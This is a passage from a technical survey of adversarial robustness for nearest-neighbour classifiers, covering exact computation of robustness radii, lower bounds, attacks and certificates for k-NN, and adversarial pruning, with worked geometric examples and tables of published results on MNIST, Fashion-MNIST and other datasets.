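Even with the right sign, the direct attack tries only one direction. Suppose x is at the origin of a plane, its same-class neighbour is at (1, 0), and there are two rivals, at (3, 0) and (0, 3.1). The attack moves x towards the rival at (3, 0) because it is slightly nearer. That route passes the same-class neighbour, so the label does not change until x has moved by 2. Moving towards the other rival changes the label after about 1.4. At an attack radius of 1.5, the direct attack therefore fails, and an experimenter would wrongly count x as robust.

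The attack also always uses the full radius. A long step can move the input through a narrow region of the other class and back into a region of its own class, so the attack may succeed at a radius of 1 but fail at 2. A proper measure of robustness cannot rise as the radius grows, because a larger radius also allows every smaller change.

For these reasons, the accuracies in the paper are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Robust 1-NN may lead partly because the attacks work better against the other classifiers. Wang and colleagues cautiously wrote in their summary that the classifier "may have good robustness properties even for reasonable data set sizes".

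They explained that they relied on attacks because there were no general methods for certifying robustness at an input. For 1-NN, however, half the margin already provides a certificate. They could have reported the share of test images that were correctly classified and had half a margin of at least r. This would have given a lower bound on robust accuracy alongside each upper bound from the attacks, and the MNIST comparison would have rested partly on proof. Exact methods for finding the smallest change that alters a 1-NN prediction appeared from 2019 onward.

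## Computing the exact robustness radius (2019 to 2025)

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri estimated robustness by attacking their classifiers, so a better attack could have lowered their figures. For 1-NN, a computer can find exactly the smallest change to an input that alters its label, in time polynomial in the number of training examples and the dimension.

Three groups arrived at the method at about the same time. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) introduced it in work on neural networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) made it fast enough for all of MNIST. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) derived it as one case of a "region-based attack" that also works on decision trees and random forests. Wang and Chaudhuri, from the 2018 work, were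 part of this last group.

### One convex program per cell

The label of an input x changes only when x enters the Voronoi cell of a training example from another class. The robustness radius at x is therefore the distance to the nearest such cell. Under Euclidean distance, every cell is convex (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*). The closest point in a convex region is easy to find because any local minimum is also the global one.

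Let b be a training example from another class (a rival, for short). The program for b is:

minimise |z − x| subject to |z − b| ≤ |z − a| for every example a of the predicted class.

Here z is the attacked input. Squaring both sides of a constraint makes |z|² cancel, which leaves

2(b − a)·z ≥ |b|² − |a|².

This is linear in z, so the problem is a quadratic program if the L2 norm measures the perturbation and a linear program if L-infinity does. Standard solvers handle both. Solving the program for every rival b and taking the smallest answer gives the radius. The classifier still finds neighbours by Euclidean distance in both cases, but the L-infinity radius can be computed directly, without a lossy conversion from L2.

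The region in this program is a little larger than the cell of b because it leaves out the walls between b and other rivals. Every point in the region is still closer to b than to any example of the predicted class, so its nearest example has a different label. Yang and colleagues keep all the walls of each cell and get the same minimum over all rivals.

Computing a complete Voronoi diagram of n points in d dimensions takes on the order of n log n + n^(d/2) steps, with d/2 rounded up, so for images of 784 pixels the exponent is 392. The programs avoid this computation by describing each cell by its inequalities, of which there are fewer than n, without listing its corners. For large ensembles of trees, as for neural networks, finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard.

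The region-based attack is optimal because it finds the closest point to the input in every region where the label differs. If the smallest of these distances is 1.58, a perturbation of size 1.58 reaches the decision boundary and no smaller one does. Yang and colleagues point out that an optimal attack therefore certifies the robustness radius. Robust accuracy on a test set can then be computed exactly, without separate upper and lower bounds.

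As written, the program does not require z to be a valid image, so z may contain pixels darker than black. An implementer can prevent this by adding two linear constraints per pixel. These constraints can never reduce the radius, so the radius computed without them does not overstate robustness.

### A cheaper bound from pairs of examples

Solving all the programs takes some work, and a good lower bound is often enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive one by considering a single rival b and a single example a of the predicted class. To make b the nearest example, the adversary must at least cross the plane halfway between a and b. The distance from x to that plane is

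(|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|),

or zero if this is negative. The adversary has to cross such a plane for every a, so the largest of these distances is a lower bound for that b. But the adversary is free to choose b, so the final bound is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

This pairwise bound is never worse than half the margin. The numerator equals (|x − b| − |x − a|) times (|x − b| + |x − a|), and by the triangle inequality the second factor is at least |a − b|. Each pair therefore gives at least half the difference between the two distances. The two bounds agree when x lies on the segment between a and b, because moving directly away from a is then the same as moving directly towards b. Elsewhere, no single direction does both, so the half-margin bound assumes a worse case than is possible.

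For example, suppose x is at (0, 0), the examples of its own class are at (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the only rival is at (0, 3). The distances from x are 1, √2 and 3, so half the margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Pairing the rival with (1, 0) gives (9 − 1)/(2√10), or about 1.265. Pairing it with (−1, 1) gives a better bound, (9 − 2)/(2√5), or about 1.565, even though (−1, 1) is further from x.

To compute the exact radius, we write z as (u, v). The two constraints are 3v − u ≥ 4, from the example at (1, 0), and u + 2v ≥ 3.5, from the one at (−1, 1). The closest point on the first line is (−0.4, 1.2), which violates the second constraint. The closest point on the second line is (0.7, 1.4), which violates the first. The solution is therefore the corner where the lines meet, (0.5, 1.5), at a distance of √2.5, or about 1.581.

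| Method | Result | What it proves about the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Half the margin | 1.000 | At least this |
| Pair with the nearest same-class example | 1.265 | At least this |
| Best pair | 1.565 | At least this |
| Exact program | 1.581 | Equal to this |
| Straight line towards the rival | 1.750 | At most this |

The last row shows the direct attack from the 2018 experiments, with the smallest step that works. Here it overestimates the radius by about a tenth, but the error has no upper limit. Suppose x is at (0, −0.1), with a same-class example at (10, −1) and a rival at (10, 1). The boundary is the horizontal axis, only 0.1 away. The straight line from x towards the rival runs almost parallel to the boundary and crosses it only after a distance of about 0.91. Half the margin underestimates the radius, at about 0.01, because the two examples are almost equally far from x. The pairwise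 bound is exact here. It improves most on half the margin when the two examples are close together and far from x.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used a picture like this to correct Sitawarin and Wagner's claim that the smallest change always lies on a straight line from the input to a training example of another class.

### Combining walls, and skipping most of them

In the worked example, the best pair gives a bound slightly below the exact radius because the closest adversarial point is at a corner, where two walls meet. A lower bound can use both walls. Adding the first constraint to six times the second gives 5u + 15v ≥ 25, or u + 3v ≥ 5. Every point in the rival's cell satisfies this inequality, and the line u + 3v = 5 is 5/√10 ≈ 1.581 from the origin, so no point in the cell can be closer than that. Anyone can check this without solving an optimization program.

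The search for the best weights is the dual of the original problem. Any nonnegative weights give a valid lower bound, and the best weights give the exact radius. The pairwise bound is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Any point inside a rival's region is a successful attack and gives an upper bound. A user can therefore stop the calculation early and still have a valid bound, although a lower bound requires a set of weights for every rival, while an upper bound requires a point in only one rival's region.

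Solving the dual is also faster. On MNIST, Wang, Liu and colleagues counted about 7,600 weights per program, of which only about 50 on average were above zero at the solution. Their solver starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts the one expected to give the largest improvement, so it never adjusts most of them. On a tenth of the MNIST training data, it ran more than 60 times faster than standard solvers.

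Skipping rivals saves even more work. An MNIST image has about 54,000 training examples from other classes, and each would need its own program. The algorithm sorts them by distance and solves the program for the nearest one to get a first attack. For each later rival, it computes the pairwise bound with a few same-class examples (eight in the experiments). If the bound exceeds the length of the shortest attack found so far, that rival cannot yield a shorter one, so the algorithm skips it. In the worked example, a second rival at (0, −6) has a pairwise bound of about 2.88 with the example at (1, 0). This is well above 1.581, so the algorithm does not need to solve that rival's program.

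Sorting and skipping left an average of 2.5 programs to solve per image. The exact calculation for 100 MNIST images took 178 seconds on a server with one processor and one graphics card, compared with 102 seconds for the pairwise bound alone. Since the exact calculation takes under two seconds per image, there is little reason to evaluate 1-NN on a dataset of this size using only attacks.

### What the exact figures showed

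Yang and colleagues compared the region-based attack with earlier attacks on nine two-class datasets. For each dataset, they averaged the length of the successful attack over 100 correctly classified test inputs, measuring length in L-infinity with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. They reduced the image datasets to 25 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The table gives their results for undefended 1-NN on six of the datasets. The approximate version of the region-based attack solves the programs for only the 50 nearest rivals.

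| Dataset | Features | Exact | Approximate | Direct attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoon | 2 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.129 |
| Fourclass | 2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.124 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.112 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 25 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.251 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 25 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | 25 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.187 | 0.244 |

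On the two-dimensional datasets, the direct attack overestimated the radius by about a fifth. On the 25-dimensional image data it was too high by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8, and on MNIST the black-box attack was too high by a factor of 3.6. For 1-NN on ones and sevens, the direct attack gave an average radius of 0.161, but changes of 0.070 on average are enough to alter the prediction. The approximate version came within 0.003 of the exact figure in every row.

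After the reduction to 25 components, a change of 0.070 is measured in components rather than pixels, so it cannot be compared with a pixel budget such as 8/255. An average radius also does not show how many inputs are robust at a given budget.

In the two Fashion-MNIST tasks, accuracy and average radius depended heavily on which classes 1-NN had to tell apart. It distinguished T-shirts from shirts (classes 0 and 6) with 80% accuracy, and the average radius was 0.029. On dresses and sandals (classes 3 and 5), it made no errors on 200 test images, and the average radius was 0.075.

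Wang, Liu and colleagues used all ten classes and the original pixels, and measured changes in L2. Over 100 correctly classified images, the exact radius averaged 1.491 on MNIST and 1.128 on Fashion-MNIST. The pairwise bound, which requires solving no programs, averaged 1.370 and 1.073, or 92% and 95% of the exact averages. Solving the programs for only the ten nearest rivals gave the exact averages to three decimals.

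The older attacks gave estimates closer to the exact radius here than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Moving straight towards a nearby image of another class overestimated the MNIST radius by 24%. Attacking a smooth substitute, like the kernel classifier in the 2018 experiments, overestimated it by only 8%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) had introduced such a substitute, with weights of e to the power of minus the squared distance. Yang and colleagues' version of this attack overestimated the radius by a factor of 3.7 on ones and sevens. The norm probably explains part of the difference, since an efficient L-infinity attack changes many coordinates by the same amount and a straight step towards one image does not. Because the error varies so much between experiments, no fixed correction factor can convert an attack's result into the exact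 radius.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also computed robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a tenth of the pixel range. On MNIST, 1-NN had an ordinary error of 3.41% and a robust error of 27.06%, for a certified robust accuracy of about 73%. On Fashion-MNIST, the errors were 23.47% and 78.25%, for a certified robust accuracy of about 22%. Because the method is exact, the attack and certified figures are identical in both cases.

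For comparison, they tested a neural network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Without an attack, it was more accurate than 1-NN, with errors of 1.07% and 9.36%, but attacks raised its error to about 82% on both datasets, and the verification method they used could not certify any image. The network is an easy baseline to beat because it appears to have had no defence, and its certified error of 100% partly reflects the weakness of the verification method. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they noted that its error without an attack is too high on harder datasets such as CIFAR and ImageNet.

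Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give a geometric reason why 1-NN might resist small changes to its input. When the training examples densely cover a surface of lower dimension than the input space, their Voronoi cells stretch at right angles to the surface. For examples spaced 0.1 apart along a straight line in the plane, the cells are strips 0.1 wide that extend forever on both sides of the line. An adversary who moves an input at right angles to the line never moves it out of its strip. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* proves that 1-NN is robust in a setting where every point's label is certain, and presents this result as the complement to the 2018 theorem about uncertain labels.

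### Why voting makes the problem hard

For k above 1, the label depends on the whole set of k nearest examples. The space divides into one cell for each possible set, and each cell has up to k(n − k) walls, one for each pairing of an example in the set with an example outside it. With 2,000 training examples, there are 2,000 cells for k = 1, about 1.3 billion for k = 3 and about 265 trillion for k = 5. Many cells are empty, but an exhaustive search has to check each one. The time is still polynomial in n for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

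Yang and colleagues therefore used their approximate version for k = 3, solving the programs only for the cells that contain one of the 50 nearest rivals. The adversarial examples it finds are valid, but it can miss the closest one, so it no longer certifies robustness. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) objected that even this version is too slow on real datasets, because each program has many constraints and many dimensions. Their attack follows the gradient of a smooth approximation to k-NN. It is fast and works for large k, but it is not guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example.

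The pairwise bound extends to larger k with almost no extra computation. With k = 3 and two classes, an attack succeeds only if at least two of the three nearest examples are rivals, so at most one can be from the same class. Each of these two rivals must be closer to the attacked input than every same-class example except possibly one. For a given rival, the adversary must therefore cross all but at most one of the halfway planes, so the second-largest distance to a plane is a lower bound. Because two rivals must meet this condition, the final bound is the second-smallest of these values over all rivals. For general odd k, the same argument uses the (k + 1)/2-th largest distance and the (k + 1)/2-th smallest value.

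Wang, Liu and colleagues tried this on the digits 0 and 8, along with an attack that solves a few well-chosen programs. The average lower bound was 2.268 for k = 1, 2.230 for k = 3 and 2.183 for k = 9, while the attack averaged 2.494, 3.089 and 3.786. They described the bounds as tight, which is fair for k = 1 but not for k = 9, where the attack's average is 73% above the lower bound. The attack results suggest that voting makes the classifier much more robust, but the lower bounds are compatible with no improvement.

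### Searching outwards

Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, avoid going through all the cells by starting at the input and working outwards. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, does the following:

1. Find the cell that contains x, and put its walls in a queue ordered by their distance from x.
2. Take the closest wall from the queue and look at the cell behind it.
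3. If the majority label there is the same, add the walls of that cell to the queue and return to step 2.
4. If the majority label is different, stop. The distance to the wall is the exact robustness radius.

The search cannot miss a closer adversarial point. The straight line from x to the closest adversarial point passes only through cells with the original label, and every wall it crosses before the end point is closer to x, so the algorithm reaches those walls first. If the algorithm runs out of time, the distance from x to the last wall it took from the queue is a certified radius, because it has already checked everything closer. Wang, Liu and colleagues had already given both an upper and a lower bound for k-NN in 2019, although Sitawarin and colleagues later wrote that no earlier method did.

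Finding the walls of each cell takes the most computation. Neighbouring cells differ by exactly one training example, and Sitawarin and colleagues prove that the incoming example must be a neighbour, in the ordinary Voronoi diagram, of at least one of the k examples in the current set. This reduces the number of candidates, but the ordinary diagram takes too long to compute in high dimensions. For k above 1, they therefore replace each example's true neighbours with its m closest training examples, which leaves at most k²m walls to test per cell. With k = 3 and m = 20, the limit is 180 walls, compared with almost 6,000 without this reduction for a training set of 2,000. The approximation may overlook a cell, so the result is not guaranteed to be optimal and stopping early no longer gives a certificate.

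They tested this version on seven datasets with k of 3, 5 and 7, again averaging over 100 test points. It found the smallest perturbations on all seven datasets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them for k = 7. The average improvement over the best competing attack fell from 11% for k = 3 to 4% for k = 7. In some cases it took ten times as long as the next-best attack.

GeoAdEx had its greatest advantage where the classes overlap, and its results there cast doubt on the apparent benefit of voting. On artificial data drawn from overlapping Gaussian distributions, it needed average perturbations of only 0.043, 0.040 and 0.043 for k of 3, 5 and 7. The older, approximate region-based attack needed 0.114, 0.178 and 0.220, which would suggest that robustness nearly doubles as k rises. Most of that apparent gain came from the older attack getting worse, since it examines a fixed number of cells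 while the total number grows rapidly with k. On the forest-cover data, the figures rose with k for every attack, including GeoAdEx (from 0.145 to 0.215), so voting may help there, although all these figures are only upper bounds on the perturbation needed.

### Certificates for larger k

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification, gives certificates for k-NN without listing any cells. It replaces the input with the region the adversary can reach, and computes a range for the distance from that region to each training example. If the largest possible distance to one example is below the smallest possible distance to another, the first is closer wherever the adversary moves the input. The method uses these comparisons to count how many votes each label is sure to get and how many it might get. If only one label can win, the prediction is certified. The amount of computation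 hardly depends on k, because the method works with one range for each of the n training examples rather than with sets of k examples.

Such a certificate is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input whose prediction an adversary could change, but it can fail to certify inputs that are robust. Suppose x is at 0 on a line, with a same-class example at 4 and a rival at 5, and the budget is 0.8. The distance to the first ranges from 3.2 to 4.8, and the distance to the second from 4.2 to 5.8. The ranges overlap, so the comparison is inconclusive, even though the decision boundary is at 4.5, well beyond the budget. This happens because the method bounds each distance separately, as if x could be in a different place for each. For k = 1 and an L2 budget, comparing the ranges is equivalent to the half-margin test, so it has the same weakness. More elaborate representations track that both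 distances depend on the same x and can certify this example, but they introduce approximation errors elsewhere.

Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, present a sound and complete method, meaning that it certifies every robust input and no others. It divides the region around the input into smaller boxes and uses a graph that records which training examples are closer to the region than others. They report significantly higher certification rates than earlier methods and say their method remains scalable. The number of possible neighbour sets has not changed, so the running time presumably depends on how many of them the adversary can reach within the budget.

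## Adversarial pruning (2019 to 2020)

In 2019, Yang and colleagues returned to a shortcut that Wang and colleagues had rejected. Their method, adversarial pruning, deletes the fewest training examples needed to leave the classes well separated. They tested it on 1-NN with their exact attack, so no better attack could lower the radii they measured.

Adversarial pruning finds the largest subset of the training set in which differently labelled examples are at least 2r apart, then trains a classifier on that subset. The radius r is its only setting. Yang and colleagues meant it as a preprocessing step for any method that predicts from nearby training examples, so they also tried it with decision trees and random forests.

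Robust 1-NN would have needed this gap of 2r to guarantee a radius of about r. By the half-margin certificate, an input at distance s from a kept example of the right class has a certified radius of at least r − s. This bound is almost r for an input very close to such an example, but the argument gives no guarantee for an input more than r from every kept example.

### Finding the fewest deletions

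Yang and colleagues build the same kind of conflict graph as Kontorovich and Weiss, with an edge between two differently labelled examples if they lie within 2r of each other. Removing every conflict with the fewest deletions again means deleting a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of examples that includes at least one end of every edge.

With two classes the graph is bipartite, so a maximum matching (a largest set of edges with no shared endpoints) again gives the answer. Each matched pair requires at least one deletion, so the minimum number of deletions is at least the size of this matching, and by König's theorem the two are equal.

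The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a maximum matching in about m√n steps for n examples and m edges. If the number of edges grows in proportion to n, ten times as many examples take about 32 times as long. Yang and colleagues found that the graph is usually sparse when r is small and the classes overlap little. They also pointed to approximate matching algorithms that run in linear time.

Building the graph also takes time, since a simple implementation compares every pair of differently labelled examples. With 6,000 examples in each class, that is 36 million distances. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) describes how to sort the distances once and reuse the list for every radius r, since the edges for any given r are the first part of the list. It also uses a newer matching algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of edges.

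### Equally small deletions, different boundaries

The smallest set of deletions is often not unique. Suppose the positive examples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the negative ones at 1.5, 3 and 4, and 2r is 1.2. The conflicts are 1 with 1.5, 1.5 with 2, and 2 with 3. The first and last share no example, so at least two deletions are needed. There are three different pairs whose deletion would remove every conflict.

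| Deleted | Positives kept | Negatives kept | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2 | 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 and 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.5, 3, 4 | 0.75 |

The label of any input between 0.75 and 3 depends on which pair the algorithm happens to delete. An input at 1 is positive under the first two choices and negative under the third.

The textbook way to turn a maximum matching into a vertex cover calls one class "left" and the other "right", and this arbitrary choice can change the decision boundary. The procedure starts at the unmatched left examples and follows edges alternately outside and inside the matching. It then deletes the left examples it did not reach and the right examples it did. If the positives are on the left, the only unmatched one is at 0. It has no conflicts, so the search stops immediately and the algorithm deletes the examples at 1 and 2, which puts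 the boundary at 0.75. If the negatives are on the left, the algorithm deletes the examples at 1.5 and 3, which puts the boundary at 3.

Adversarial pruning is unstable because it has no rule for choosing between equally small sets of deletions. The same instability led Wang and colleagues to protect some examples before solving the matching problem.

### A ceiling for every classifier

The number of deletions also limits how robust any classifier can be on the same examples. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) derived this limit to choose sensible perturbation budgets for their experiments on decision trees.

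If two differently labelled examples lie within 2r of each other, an adversary with budget r can move both to the same point. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it must be wrong on at least one of the two. A matching is a set of such pairs that share no examples, so each pair adds at least one error. Every classifier, including a neural network, therefore makes at least as many errors under attack as there are pairs in the largest matching. On the line, with a budget of 0.6, no classifier can be robustly correct on more than four of the six examples.

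After adversarial pruning, 1-NN reaches this upper limit on its own training set if the classifier, the pruning and the budget all use the same distance. Every kept example is more than 2r from any kept example of another class, so 1-NN labels it correctly under any perturbation within the budget. The number of deleted examples equals the minimum number of errors that any classifier must make on the training set under such perturbations.

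All three boundaries in the table reach the maximum robust accuracy on the training set, four out of six, so this measure cannot distinguish between them. They would generally differ on new inputs. Optimality on the training set is a weak guarantee by itself, just as plain 1-NN makes no errors on its training set without an attack but can still make many on new data.

### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, the graph is no longer bipartite, and finding the fewest deletions is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues suggest a greedy algorithm that deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. "Greedy" can mean two different algorithms here, and only one has this guarantee.

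The algorithm with the guarantee picks any remaining conflict, deletes both examples, and repeats until no conflicts are left. Any solution must delete at least one example from each of these pairs, so the algorithm deletes at most twice the minimum. The other greedy algorithm repeatedly deletes the example with the most conflicts. *Graph Minors Meet Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this algorithm works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to stay within any constant factor of the minimum.

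On the line, if the algorithm picks the conflict between 1.5 and 2 first, deleting those two examples removes every conflict. If it picks the conflict between 1 and 1.5 first, the conflict between 2 and 3 remains, so it deletes four examples and keeps only those at 0 and 4. The classes are still separated, and Yang and colleagues point out that robustness does not depend on finding the smallest set of deletions. But unnecessary deletions remove information and can leave test inputs further from the nearest example of their own class.

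The ceiling on robust accuracy also becomes more complicated with more than two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes it with a linear program, for classifiers that assign a probability to each label. The program must include overlaps among the neighbourhoods of three or more examples, as well as overlaps between pairs.

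Suppose three examples from three classes are each within 2r of the other two. A classifier that gives each point a fixed label can be robustly correct on only one of them. A classifier that picks labels at random can do better if no point is within r of all three examples. Where two neighbourhoods overlap, it gives each of the two labels probability one half, so it is correct on each example at least half the time, or 1.5 out of 3 on average. If some point is within r of all three, the three labels' probabilities there add up to at most 1, so the advantage disappears.

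### Pruning compared with Robust 1-NN

Robust 1-NN requires a confidence threshold Δ and a failure probability δ in addition to a radius. It uses Δ and δ to select examples that must be kept, then deletes as few of the others as possible to separate the classes. Adversarial pruning can delete any example, so it chooses the largest of all the separated subsets, while Robust 1-NN is limited to those that contain every example it must keep. If both methods require the same gap between classes, adversarial pruning therefore never keeps fewer examples.

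Keeping more examples can produce a worse classifier. Suppose the required gap is 1, and a positive example at 0 has two examples mislabelled as negative beside it, at −0.5 and 0.5. Hundreds of other positives lie further out on both sides, beginning at −1.6 and 1.6. Adversarial pruning deletes the positive at 0, because that one deletion removes both conflicts, and this leaves a region about 2 units wide that is wrongly classified as negative. Robust 1-NN takes a vote among many neighbours, which labels the whole area positive, so it keeps the example at 0. It must then delete both negatives, after which the whole region is correctly classified as positive.

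The vote needs plenty of data. With the original settings, Robust 1-NN would need 71 neighbours, but the line has only six examples, so it could not break the tie there.

Wang and colleagues aimed to match the Bayes-optimal classifier's robustness, whereas Yang and colleagues presented adversarial pruning as a finite-sample approximation to the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible astuteness at radius r. Yang and colleagues argued informally for this approximation, and *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved guarantees in the limit of large samples.

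### Results against the exact attack

Yang and colleagues tested the defences on the nine two-class datasets they had used for the attacks. They scored each defence by dividing the average robustness radius after the defence by the average before it, so a score above 1 means the classifier became more robust. They set r to 0.3 and again measured perturbations in L-infinity. For adversarial augmentation, they added one attacked copy of each training example.

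The table gives the scores for 1-NN and the effect of adversarial pruning on accuracy without an attack, which Yang and colleagues measured on 200 test inputs per dataset.

| Dataset | Examples kept by pruning | Accuracy before and after pruning | Pruning score | Robust 1-NN score | Augmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 86% | 97.5%, 96.5% | 1.39 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | 61% | 80.0%, 76.5% | 2.59 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
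| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | 87% | 100%, 98.0% | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 92.0%, 84.0% | 2.78 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100%, 75.0% | 3.09 | 3.09 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5%, 66.0% | 4.69 | 4.69 | 0.83 |
| Forest cover | 71% | 72.5%, 68.5% | 4.38 | 4.38 | 0.61 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0%, 95.0% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Australian | 93% | 80.5%, 82.0% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.64 |

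Adversarial pruning increased the average radius on every dataset. On the image tasks, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. The drop on MNIST was two images out of 200, which is too few to measure the effect reliably. Many of the deleted 1s and 7s look alike, judging by the examples in Yang and colleagues' appendix.

Augmentation made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets, probably because an exact attack puts each copy just across the decision boundary, where its label conflicts with those of the examples on that side. With one example in each class, this halves the robustness radius of both examples.

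Robust 1-NN never scored higher than adversarial pruning. Yang and colleagues believed the difference between the two optimal classifiers caused this, but their experiments did not isolate that cause. On four datasets, the two methods' scores are identical to two decimals, as one would expect if no examples were protected or if the protected examples would have survived anyway. With the original settings, to be protected, an example in the diabetes data needs more than 95% agreement among 138 neighbours out of only 568 training examples, and plain 1-NN is right only about 70% of the time on this dataset.

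Yang and colleagues used the same pruned sets to train 3-NN, single decision trees and random forests, and every score at r = 0.3 was again above 1. On MNIST the gains were modest, at 1.13 for 3-NN and 1.26 for random forests. The 3-NN and random forest scores rely on an approximate attack, so they are weaker evidence than the 1-NN results. For single trees on MNIST, a defence designed for trees scored 3.97, compared with 1.32 for adversarial pruning.

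### Accuracy and the choice of r

Raising r increased the average radius further, but on some datasets accuracy collapsed.

| 1-NN on | r | Examples kept | Accuracy | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | No pruning | 13,007 | 97.5% | 0.070 |
| | 0.1 | 13,004 | 97.5% | 0.072 |
| | 0.3 | 11,128 | 96.5% | 0.097 |
| | 0.5 | 6,783 | 81.0% | 0.118 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 against 6 | No pruning | 12,000 | 80.0% | 0.029 |
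| | 0.1 | 11,509 | 82.0% | 0.031 |
| | 0.3 | 7,348 | 76.5% | 0.075 |
| | 0.5 | 6,000 | 49.5% | Not given |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 5 | No pruning | 12,000 | 100% | 0.075 |
| | 0.1 | 11,999 | 100% | 0.075 |
| | 0.3 | 10,477 | 98.0% | 0.089 |
| | 0.5 | 8,139 | 94.5% | 0.104 |

On T-shirts and shirts (classes 0 and 6), light pruning raised accuracy slightly, as it did on the Australian data. This agrees with Kontorovich and Weiss's finding that pruning can remove harmful noise, although the gain here is only four images. At r = 0.5, half the examples remained and accuracy was no better than guessing.

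*Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* (2020), a UCSD ML blog post about the method, describes the deleted examples as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A classifier trained on the remaining examples can be accurate and robust near them, but may be wrong on inputs like the deleted ones.

### Why a high score can mislead

The highest score in the main table, 4.69 on diabetes, belongs to pruned 1-NN at r = 0.3, which was right on 66.0% of the test set. Pruned 3-NN at r = 0.5 had the same accuracy and gave every patient the same label. Despite its large average radius, pruned 1-NN had therefore learned almost nothing useful, since a constant answer is just as accurate and has an unlimited robustness radius. At r = 0.5, the score for 1-NN rose to 10.71 while its accuracy stayed at 66.0%.

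The score does not reflect these losses because Yang and colleagues averaged the radius only over inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, drawing 100 of them separately for each classifier. If a defence makes the classifier mislabel inputs near the boundary, those inputs drop out of the average. Suppose four inputs have radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and a new classifier mislabels the first two but leaves the other radii unchanged. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.3, although no input has become more robust. This matters most on Fourclass, where pruning caused 1-NN to mislabel a quarter of the test set.

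Yang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the size of the perturbation, but again only for inputs that each classifier labelled correctly without an attack. Every curve therefore starts at 100%, however accurate the classifier is. To estimate robust accuracy, readers have to multiply each curve by the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues could have reported robust accuracy directly, since the exact attack gives the radius at every input. Their appendix also omits the accuracy of Robust 1-NN and augmentation, so readers cannot fairly compare all three defences from the scores.

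### The gap and the distance used in the experiments

The radii are far below r, even on the examples that count towards the average. With r = 0.3, the average was 0.097 on MNIST and 0.075 on T-shirts and shirts. The distance between test inputs and training examples is one reason, and there are at least two others.

The experiments seem to have required a gap of r instead of 2r. With features scaled to between 0 and 1, no two training examples can be more than 1 apart in L-infinity. At r = 0.5, a gap of 2r would therefore put every pair of differently labelled examples in conflict, and only one class would survive. For dresses and sandals, with 6,000 training images each, that would leave 6,000 images. Yang and colleagues report that 8,139 remained, with an accuracy of 94.5%. They also call r the "separation parameter" in the instructions for their code, which fits a gap of r. If the gap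 was r, the main results are for classes only 0.3 apart, and even with matching distances the certified radius would be at most 0.15.

The other reason is that Yang and colleagues pruned by L-infinity distance, while 1-NN found its neighbours by Euclidean distance. The half-margin argument requires the same distance throughout. For example, suppose a training image and a rival differ by 0.3 in one of the 25 components and by 0.05 in each of the other 24. The L-infinity distance between them is 0.3, so pruning keeps both. If every component of the first image moves by 0.05 towards the rival, the resulting image is at a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from both the original and the rival, so it is on the decision boundary. With a gap of 0.3, the guaranteed radius at a training example is therefore only 0.05, a third of what a matching distance would give.

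Pruning by Euclidean distance would restore the certificate for L2 perturbations. L-infinity distance is also a problem when all features are 0 or 1, because any two different examples are then exactly 1 apart. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues reduced the images to 25 principal components before pruning, so their results do not show how well pruning works on raw pixels. All nine tasks have two classes, so the experiments also did not test the approximate algorithms for more than two classes.

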